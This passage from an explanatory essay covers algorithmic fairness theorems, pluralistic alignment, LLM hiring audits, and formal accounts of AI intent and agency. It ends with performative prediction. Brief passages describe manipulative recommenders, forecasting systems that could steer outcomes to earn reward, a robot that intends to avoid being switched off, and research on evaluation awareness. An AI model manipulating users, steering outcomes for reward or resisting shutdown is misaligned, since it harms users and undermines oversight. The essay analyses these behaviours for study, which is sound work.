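| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
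| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A designer could instead require equal error rates, with a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The second group would then have 160 false flags and its 160 correct ones. A flag would be correct 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, so a judge would have good reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the group.

The identity also shows that the difference in base rates can account for most of the COMPAS gap. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black ones, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants.

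Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: people who reoffend should have the same average score y in both groups, and people who don't should have the same average score x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

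(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Two different base rates can satisfy this equation only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. So no scoring method meets all three conditions unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to a panel of human judges.

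### A choice that training can't make

The fairness theorems expose a difficulty beyond misspecification, which is that designers may want things no system can deliver together. Each criterion is reasonable, but better labels or more data will not reconcile them without making prediction perfect. Somebody therefore has to choose among them, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a choice.

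Economists had reached a similar conclusion about preferences decades earlier. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen for the point that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individuals' assessments of their own well-being alone. It also needs collective judgements about which values to pursue, and these will override some people's values. The work on classifiers adds a proof with very few assumptions, about a product that courts were using, and anyone can calculate whom each choice disadvantages.

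That harm depends on what people do with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. The average difference in penalty between black and white defendants who don't reoffend is the range of penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With penalties of one and three years, the COMPAS figures give 2 × 0.214 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months more for black defendants.

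However, some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support. A false positive then gives someone help they didn't need, and a false negative denies help to someone who needed it. On the same COMPAS table, white defendants would have the stronger complaint, because the program missed 48% of the white defendants who went on to reoffend. A different error rate matters even though the classifier is the same, which is good evidence that the right concept depends on a system's role.

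The theorems do not show that the measured base rates are accurate. Arrests are a proxy for crime, and if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is measurement error. Predictions can also influence where police look. Someone who cites the impossibility result to defend a score still has to justify using arrests as the label.

### Whose labels a classifier learns

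Whether a comment is toxic depends on whom one asks, unlike rearrest, which is at least a recorded event. Developers usually pay several annotators to label each comment and train the classifier on the majority's answer. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that in one toxicity dataset, more than a third of annotators on average disagree with any "toxic" label, even after a correction for careless errors. A toxicity classifier's score on one standard measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, drops from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test takes account of labels from outside the majority.

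Their alternative is to train a model that predicts how each annotator would label a new comment. The person deploying the classifier then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines those votes into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

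Suppose ten people label a comment that insults a minority group, and three of them belong to that group. All three call the comment toxic, as does one of the other seven. Only four of the ten votes are for toxic, so a majority vote labels the comment acceptable. Giving the minority half the seats on a jury would raise the toxic vote to (1 + 1/7)/2, or 57%, and reverse the decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for a toxicity classifier. Compared with the annotators of a large existing dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment shows that a majority vote had been settling a contested question without anyone having to defend the answer. It doesn't show that the new classifications were better, and Gordon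 and colleagues don't think a neutral standard exists for judging this.

They distinguish their subject, "disparate beliefs", from group fairness, which concerns "disparate outcomes". For example, a platform could remove comments by Black and white users at equal rates but consult only white annotators about what counts as toxic.

### Pluralistic alignment

Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that much alignment research avoided this question by assuming one person and one system. In practice, developers train a reward model on comparisons from many labelers. If 60% of them prefer answer y₁ to y₂, the usual formula gives y₁ a score about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A system that shows users the higher-scoring answer will show y₁ every time. The preference of the other 40% has no effect on which answer users see, just as the minority's choice has no effect on the final label when annotators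 vote.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways a model could reflect disagreement instead:

- **Overton pluralism**, named after the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of ethics.
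- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

They call distributional pluralism a form of calibration, though to people's opinions rather than the truth. If 30% of a population believes something false, a distributionally pluralistic model will assert it 30% of the time, which is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to answer a patient. Their tests suggest that post-training reduces it. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance between a model's answers and those of Americans rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, where 0 is a perfect match. Both models are now old, and the change was much smaller for GPT-3.

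Sorensen and colleagues also build directly on jury learning. They propose benchmarks that estimate each juror's rating jᵢ of an answer and combine the n ratings with a welfare function such as

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where a higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. At α = 0, w is the ordinary average, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose two jurors rate one answer 9 and 1, and another answer 4 and 4. The average favours the first answer, 5 to 4. At α = 0.5 the answers tie at 4, and above that the second one wins. The formula doesn't say which α is right. It also assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's, which may be false.

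Work on pluralism also faces a familiar auditing problem. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two equally large groups in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A risk score can likewise be calibrated overall but not within groups.

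Two of the three kinds of pluralism already had close counterparts among classifiers. Choosing a jury steers a classifier towards a perspective, and other researchers had trained classifiers to predict what share of annotators would choose each label. Overton pluralism is the new one, because a moderation system has to keep or remove a comment, whereas a chat model can explain three views of a dispute and leave the reader to decide. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this requires long answers, so the form of the output does matter here. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

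### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that technical fairness criteria break down for general-purpose large language models (LLMs). Their four separate arguments differ a good deal in strength.

*Unawareness.* Some lenders try to be fair by keeping attributes such as gender out of a model's inputs. Goldman Sachs defended the Apple Card on these grounds after married couples noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands. A lender can delete a column from a spreadsheet, but such attributes appear throughout the text a language model learns from, and the model can infer a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing the attributes would also damage the text. A story in which Alice finds Brazil easy because she grew up in Portugal makes little sense without Portugal. These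 objections seem right, but little is lost by giving up unawareness, because it never protected people well. The cost predictor that Obermeyer and colleagues audited was biased against Black patients even though it did not use race as an input.

*Fairness to content producers.* A search engine can aim to give comparable websites or businesses comparable exposure. This criterion still works when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco. But if the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer from what it learned on several websites and send no visitors to any of them. The websites then meet the criterion because they all get zero exposure, but it no longer measures what people cared about, which was whether producers get something in return for their work. This problem is new and arises because the chatbot replaces its sources instead of ranking them.

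Group fairness criteria need a defined population, a decision and a list of protected attributes. Broward County's release decisions supply all three, but a general-purpose model has no single population, and the attributes it should ignore vary with the use. A loan decision should ignore gender, while a medical one may depend on it. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair across every population it might serve. Many uses, such as drafting an email, also have no correct label against which to count false positives. This is the best argument Anthis and colleagues make, but it applies because the model is general-purpose. A hypothetical classifier that thousands of institutions used for unrelated decisions would face most of the same difficulties.

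Composing two fair components can produce an unfair system. Suppose two résumé filters each pass half the men and half the women. If both filters pass the same men but their decisions about women are independent, half the men get through both filters and only a quarter of the women do. The problem is serious for language models because their output often goes to other models, but it can also arise with classifiers alone, as in this example.

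Anthis and colleagues concede that they did not develop any of this mathematically, so they use "impossibility" in a weaker sense than Kleinberg and colleagues do. They establish that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair once and for all, and they recommend evaluating models in particular contexts.

### Auditing a language model as a classifier

A language model used only to screen résumés is doing a classifier's job, and auditors can test it as one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. For each candidate, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the employer should arrange a phone interview.

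GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 2.12% of all pairs. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

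*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains the rule of thumb that American regulators use for such gaps. They treat it as initial evidence of discrimination if a protected group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the majority's. A gap of 2.12 percentage points passes if the model accepts 50% of majority candidates (47.88/50 ≈ 0.96) but fails if it accepts 10% (7.88/10 ≈ 0.79). The rule is unreliable for small groups, a weakness of single-number audits that Ferrara (2026) examines in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. If everyone has a 50% chance of selection, a group of 20 applicants will fall below the four-fifths line by chance about 13% of the time.

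The résumé audit tests something close to demographic parity among candidates with identical qualifications. It can't test equalized odds or calibration, because the candidates are invented and have no job performance to measure. Employers have a similar problem, since they don't find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

Even within hiring, the result depends on which decision the auditors examine and whether the model can abstain. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions a higher average, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When 300 résumés had identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the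 estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that, for software engineering jobs, models selected Black applicants more often than White ones when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, but selected White applicants more often when they could decline to choose.

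The reply to Anthis and colleagues therefore holds, within limits. A language model with one defined task can be as easy to audit as any other classifier, but an employer can learn little about salary decisions from a clean result for interview decisions.

### Allocation and representation

A system causes a *harm of allocation* when it unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, such as an interview, a loan or pretrial release, from members of a group. It causes a *harm of representation* when it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, popularized this distinction in a 2017 lecture. Anthis and colleagues mention a study in which a language model tended to continue a sentence about two Muslims with violent words. The text wronged the people it described, even though nobody lost a job or a loan because of it.

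Keita and colleagues looked for both kinds of harm in their audit. Besides estimating salaries, the models wrote short recommendations, which used more words for warmth and fewer for agency when the résumé was the female version. Most of this difference depended on the adjectives that the researchers had put into the résumés, and names and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect. The models apparently reproduced a stereotype already in the résumés more than they added one, but a recruiter would read the same recommendation in both cases.

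The group fairness criteria offer little help with representation, because there is usually no correct outcome to compare with. It is unclear, for example, whether half the pictures of chief executives should show women or whether the share should match that of actual chief executives. Demographic parity gives a definite answer, but the answer is not always sensible. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of soldiers and politicians from periods in which nearly all of them were white men.

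Classifiers and generative models can both cause harms of allocation and harms of representation. A photo app that labels women in white coats "nurse" and men in white coats "doctor" is a classifier, and it stereotypes both groups. A language model that screens résumés allocates interviews. Allocation requires that someone act on the output, and representation requires that someone see it, so both depend on the system's role. One sentence can do both kinds of harm. If the lesion chat model tells a patient with dark skin that only white people get skin cancer, it misrepresents who is at risk, and a patient who believes it may never make an appointment.

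## Intent and agency

Group fairness criteria don't depend on whether a system intends to treat anyone unfairly, but intent alignment, the narrow sense of alignment, depends on what a system is trying to do. A common argument is that a classifier isn't trying to do anything.

There are at least three accounts of what it means for a system to have aims. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it depends on whether we can predict the system well by treating it as if it had aims. On a causal account, it depends on whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Under a formal definition of intent, a system intends a particular outcome if it acted in order to bring that outcome about.

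### The intentional stance

Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If we assume that the lesion agent wants its patient to be healthy and believes that a lesion is dangerous, we can predict, without knowing anything about its network, that it will order a biopsy. Dennett calls anything we can predict well this way "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that people, unlike apples, pass this test. It adds that language models seem to pass too, because their use of newly invented names is easier to explain by attributing intentions to them than by describing their implementation.

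The intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals, is very permissive without some measure of how much it helps. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves, within a simple mathematical framework, that a system is the unique best solution for some goal exactly when it is deterministic, so even a rock would qualify.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply such a measure. They pick a candidate utility function, which gives a number to each outcome, and model a system that pursues it with some degree of competence but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the probability of an option d is proportional to

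exp(β × expected utility of d),

where β is the competence that fits the observed behaviour best. The score is the average log probability that this model gives to the system's actual choices, minus the same figure for uniform guessing. A mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

The same calculation applies to the lesion classifier. If a photograph determines the diagnosis and the classifier labels 80% of photographs correctly, its score with accuracy as the utility is 0.19, the same as the mouse's. If the utility is instead patients' health and nobody acts on the labels, the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards a utility it can't affect.

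Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze without cheese, every behaviour scores 0, so the score can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. It is also unclear how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and the lesion agent might want biopsies, healthy patients or revenue. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it is hardly an objection to Dennett, because the intentional stance, as described in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), never involved a claim that there is an observer-independent fact about which systems are agents.

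### Agents as systems that would adapt

A prediction test uses only a system's behavior, so it can wrongly count something as an agent when it produces a result by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

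The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does equally well on the original ice, but it will still go right after the change.

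The definition also requires that the system can learn about the change, through repeated trials or an explanation, and that it responds because of what its action does. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the position of the cheese.

The result also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they model the lesion agent's biopsies but leave out the revenue from them, the method may identify biopsies as something the agent values for its own sake.

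### Intended outcomes and side effects

An agent's action usually has many effects, and the agent intends only some of them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays $50,000 and the garage is worth $20,000 to him, so he gains $30,000 from the fire and nothing from leaving the garage alone. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone and gain $50,000 instead of $30,000, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, his gains would not change and he would still set the fire, so he did not intend to destroy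 the car, even if he knew that he would.

Ward and colleagues represent such cases with causal influence diagrams. These have squares for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utilities, and the arrows show which variables influence which. (An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.) Bob's diagram contains the path

fire → insurance payment → Bob's utility,

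and a separate arrow from the fire to Alice's car, which leads nowhere. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. In other words, the decision must influence the outcome, and the outcome must influence the utility. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since an outcome can lie on such a path without being a reason for the choice.

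The definition also covers means to an end. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans and to avoid being switched off, because it could skip the steps it takes toward either outcome if that outcome were guaranteed. Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend this death, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

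### Does a classifier meet the condition?

The argument that classifiers lack intent combines this path condition with the fact that, in ordinary supervised learning, the correct label does not depend on the system's output. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw supervised learning with arrows from both the system's answer and the true state to the system's utility, but no arrow from the answer to the state.

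Suppose the lesion classifier answers "malignant", which matches the archive. If we guaranteed that the lesion was malignant whatever the classifier answered, "benign" would still be wrong, so the classifier would still answer "malignant". It therefore did not intend the lesion to be malignant. It also could not intend the patient's recovery, because recovery does not affect its training score.

On this definition, a classifier could still intend to be accurate, if we credit it with a utility at all. To see this, we can add a variable to the diagram for whether the answer matches the label. The answer influences the match, the match influences the score, and guaranteeing a match would make every answer equally good. This conclusion agrees with the result from MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The argument therefore shows only that an ordinary classifier has no intentions about patients,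 which are the kind that could lead it to harm them.

The table applies the path condition to other systems, assuming that developers tuned the chat model on patients' ratings and trained the agent on patients' health.

| System | Outcome | Does the output influence the outcome? | Does the outcome influence the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Yes | Yes, if we count its designers' target |
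| Lesion classifier | Patient's health | Only if someone acts on the score | No |
| Lesion chat model | Patient's approval | Yes | Yes |
| Lesion agent | Patient's health | Yes | Yes |
| Recommender trained on watch time | What users watch | Yes | Yes |
| Base language model | A reader's reaction | Only if someone reads the text | No |

The condition does not separate classifiers from generative models. A base language model generates text but does not meet the condition, because it was trained to predict text that people had already written, and readers' reactions to its output did not affect its training. A recommender that only outputs a score for each video can meet the condition.

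Ward and colleagues analyze a video recommender. Each user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches a video if it matches this preference or is addictive. The system can maximize watch time by matching preferences or by showing everyone addictive videos. Either way, it intends users to watch, because if they were going to watch regardless, any other choice would be as good. Under this definition, the helpful and manipulative recommenders therefore intend the same outcome. But if a user falls asleep with the app running, the system gets its reward without having intended the user to fall asleep, because it couldn't have influenced that.

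Giving the lesion classifier a new role can supply the first half of the path. Its score starts to influence a patient's health when a dermatologist acts on it. The second half is still missing, because the classifier learned from old diagnoses. (It can appear if the clinic retrains on labels that the scores have themselves affected.)

### Frozen policies and the processes that train them

A thermostat satisfies the path condition, yet few people would say that it intends to warm a room. Kenton and colleagues' definition explains why, because a thermostat does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes thermostats for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues do, however, count the thermostat together with its creation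 process as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring.

They say the same about reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze a policy's parameters after training, and most frozen policies would not adapt if their actions began to have different effects. A policy therefore generally passes the test only when it is considered together with the process that trained it.

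A frozen lesion classifier and a frozen game-playing policy both fail to meet the definition, which makes it hard to use the definition to separate classifiers from agents. Everitt and colleagues accept that a frozen policy's utility is "a kind of fiction", since the policy no longer receives any reward. They still attribute a utility to it because it acts as if it were maximizing the reward from training, which helps to predict what it will do. But a frozen classifier also acts as if it were maximizing accuracy, so this defence does not separate the two either.

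Comparing the training processes works better. If the game's designers swap two buttons, so that "jump" makes the character duck, retraining will produce a policy that presses the other button. If the clinic starts giving patients with high scores later appointments rather than earlier ones, retraining the lesion classifier on the same archive will produce the same classifier, even though using its scores now harms the patients who most need help. The classifier would change only if the labels or the measure of error changed. Both systems get whatever aims they have from training, but only the game-player's training depends on the effects of its outputs.

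The distinction can be hard to see from a system's design. Some researchers proposed that a recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the user model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the user model and, through it, the recommender's policy. The system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the user model only predicts clicks, as a classifier would.

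### Language models that adapt when told

A deployed chat model has frozen parameters too, but it can adapt when a user tells it that its actions now have different consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes adaptation within a conversation from training, and warns that adaptation doesn't imply agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* counts both changes in behaviour in response to context and changes to the underlying function as forms of adaptation.

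There is a good case that such a model can pass Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining. They classify humans as agents because humans usually adapt when told about a change, and they mention ordinary language as an easy way to tell them. A person has fairly stable dispositions to respond to what others say, and we still regard the person as adapting, so the model's unchanging overall mapping from prompts to replies need not mean that it fails to adapt.

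Ward and colleagues applied a behavioural version of their definition of intent to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Under this version, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They gave GPT-4 a situation, then repeated it with the outcome already guaranteed.

| Situation | Added information | Change in GPT-4's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who fears a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It recommends aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | It intended the user to get medical help |
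| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | It stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| The same | The user mentions an apple | None: it keeps hinting at a banana | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| A user wants a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | It refuses, having translated them before | It intended the user to learn how to make it |

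In a further test, researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", as one would expect if "monkey" was a means to an end.

They also applied the definition to the CoinRun agents. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by this definition it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to get the coin, so it had intended to get it.

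The explosives case looks like a mistake, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Or the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm, in which case it may have meant to instruct the user the first time.

Information that guarantees an outcome can also be evidence about something else, so a system may change its output in response without having pursued that outcome. For example, a lesion classifier that reads the patient's notes as well as the photograph may give a higher score when the notes mention a booked biopsy, because patients with a booked biopsy are more often ill. The classifier was not trying to get the patient a biopsy. A base language model could similarly change its medical advice after reading that an ambulance is coming, because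 people usually change their advice at that point.

Kenton and colleagues require that a system respond because of its action's effects, which would help here. The classifier's score would rise even if nobody were ever going to see it, so the score's effects can't be why it rises. Ward and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4 meets this requirement, so their results are suggestive at best.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides more systematic evidence that models adapt to stated consequences. Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They tested whether one number z, which they interpret as the model's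 degree of belief, could predict all its answers.

Some prompts specified the stakes. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, for example, the model should act whenever the probability is above 1/3. With τ for this threshold, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit P(act) = α + β(logit z − logit τ),

where logit x = ln(x/(1 − x)), and α and β are the same however the prompt describes the stakes. For the most capable models, the formula accurately predicted decisions under a type of description, and in an area, that had played no part in fitting it. It explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. It did much worse for weaker models.

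A capable language model can therefore do a classifier's job and also adjust when told about new stakes, whereas someone at the clinic has to move the lesion classifier's threshold. But the stakes in these experiments came from the prompt. The results show that models can adopt an aim on request, which is different from having one that persists without a request.

### Search inside a classifier

The causal tests treat a system as a black box, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search. They distinguish what a system was optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap, for example, was optimized to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't perform any search itself. They think most image classifiers are like the bottle cap, though they allow that any sufficiently expressive network might learn to search.

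A simple model of theirs indicates when training would favour this. Suppose training has P units of optimization effort to spend, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Equipping the system to do x units of search for itself uses up f(x) of the effort, and the remainder is spread over the N situations. Each situation then benefits from

(P − f(x))/N + x

units in total. If P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x is 1 for two kinds of situation, 5 for ten, and 10, the most that training can afford, for twenty or more. Search therefore pays in varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting systems to narrow tasks as a way to make learned search less likely, and grading lesions is a narrow task.

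Other scoring tasks could favour search more. A classifier that labels chess positions as won or lost for White might do better if it looked through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to do something similar. It searches through future states to score each action.

Even so, a system can search without intent. The chess classifier's search would look for moves that help White, but its label does not affect the game. If we guaranteed that White would win, the label "lost" would be wrong, so the classifier did not intend the win. The generative classifiers in Li and colleagues' study already perform a small search over labels, but only to find the one that best fits the photograph.

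A lesion classifier could have intentions about patients only if it ranked its possible scores by their predicted consequences. For example, it might report 0.9 instead of 0.3 because it predicted that the dermatologist would then order a biopsy. Training on fixed labels doesn't reward this ranking and penalizes the resulting inaccuracy. The ranking could arise only as a by-product of something that training does reward.

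### The designer's intent, and a warning about words

Another way to deal with the classifier is to look for intent in the people around it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) takes this approach to algorithms that mislead. A developer decides what information an algorithm operates on. If the developer builds the algorithm to promote a claim that the algorithm does not encode as true, that is "an explicit design choice", and the developer is responsible for it.

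This suits classifiers well. Suppose a hospital learns from an audit that its cost predictor passes over sicker Black patients, but keeps using it to save money. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the hospital does not intend the disparity, just as Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car. But their definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. By that standard, the hospital intends the disparity, and we can say so without attributing aims to the predictor.

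The approach works less well for an agent that has learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent's trainers wanted it to get the coin, but it ran to the wall. Their intentions explain why they rewarded the coin but don't help predict where the agent will go next.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns against describing language models too freely in mental terms. Saying that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed is harmless because nobody takes it literally, but people may take similar statements about language models literally. A person who tells a friend which country lies south of Rwanda intends to inform the friend. Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system has no such intent, because it doesn't understand that anyone is asking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) finds the same problem in research on AI scheming. One study measured how accurately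 language models classified transcripts as coming from evaluations or not, and the researchers described the better-than-chance result as "evaluation awareness".

Ward and colleagues reply that the vocabulary is safe to use if anyone can test its definition by experiment. This is partly true, but the explosives example shows that a precise test can still give a doubtful answer. The role a model is playing also complicates matters. *Lessons from a Chimp* points out that one model can play many roles, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a chatbot's first-person statements as pretend play. For example, GPT-4 intended to elicit the word "banana" only while the instruction was in place.

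In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that his concern is with how people use words, and that such language requires less caution as systems become able to act and to find things out. He holds that the concept of belief originally applied to creatures that change what they do after observing the world. The lesion classifier never examines the lesion again. The chat model can ask the patient a question but has to rely on the answer. The agent can order a second photograph in three months and cancel the biopsy if the lesion has gone.

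## Predictions that change what they predict

The lesion classifier had no intentions about patients because its labels came from an old archive that its scores could not affect. Suppose the clinic now retrains it every year on recent patients. Dermatologists biopsy the lesions with high scores, and the clinic records every unbiopsied lesion as benign. A low score then helps produce the label that confirms it. The classifier still returns only a number, but that number now affects the labels used to train and test the classifier.

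### When answers affect labels

Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram of supervised learning in which the system can earn more reward only by giving a better answer. A second diagram adds an arrow from the answer to the true state, so an answer can also earn reward by changing the world to match it. Their example is a system that predicts share prices and receives its labels after traders have reacted. It might predict that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system gets full reward.

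A system has an incentive to steer, in this sense, when some answer would score better because of its effect on the outcome. The incentive doesn't guarantee that the system will steer. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even if they do have one after deployment. The added arrow changes what the system does only if something compares answers by the scores they lead to.

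### Accurate forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for a prediction that affects the outcome it predicts. The effect can make the prediction more accurate or less accurate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which may lead people to buy goods early and so push prices up. A forecast that one candidate is nearly certain to win an election may keep that candidate's supporters at home and make the result closer.

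A forecast is self-consistent, also called a fixed point or performatively stable, if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. The performatively optimal forecast is the one with the best expected score once its own effect is taken into account. These forecasts generally differ, even under a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

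q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

Setting q equal to p gives p = 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast. The expected Brier loss is again the sum of the squared error, (p − q)², and the variance of the outcome, q(1 − q). A forecaster can ordinarily change only the squared error, but here the forecast changes both terms because q depends on p.

| Forecast p | True probability q | Squared error | Variance | Expected loss |
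|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

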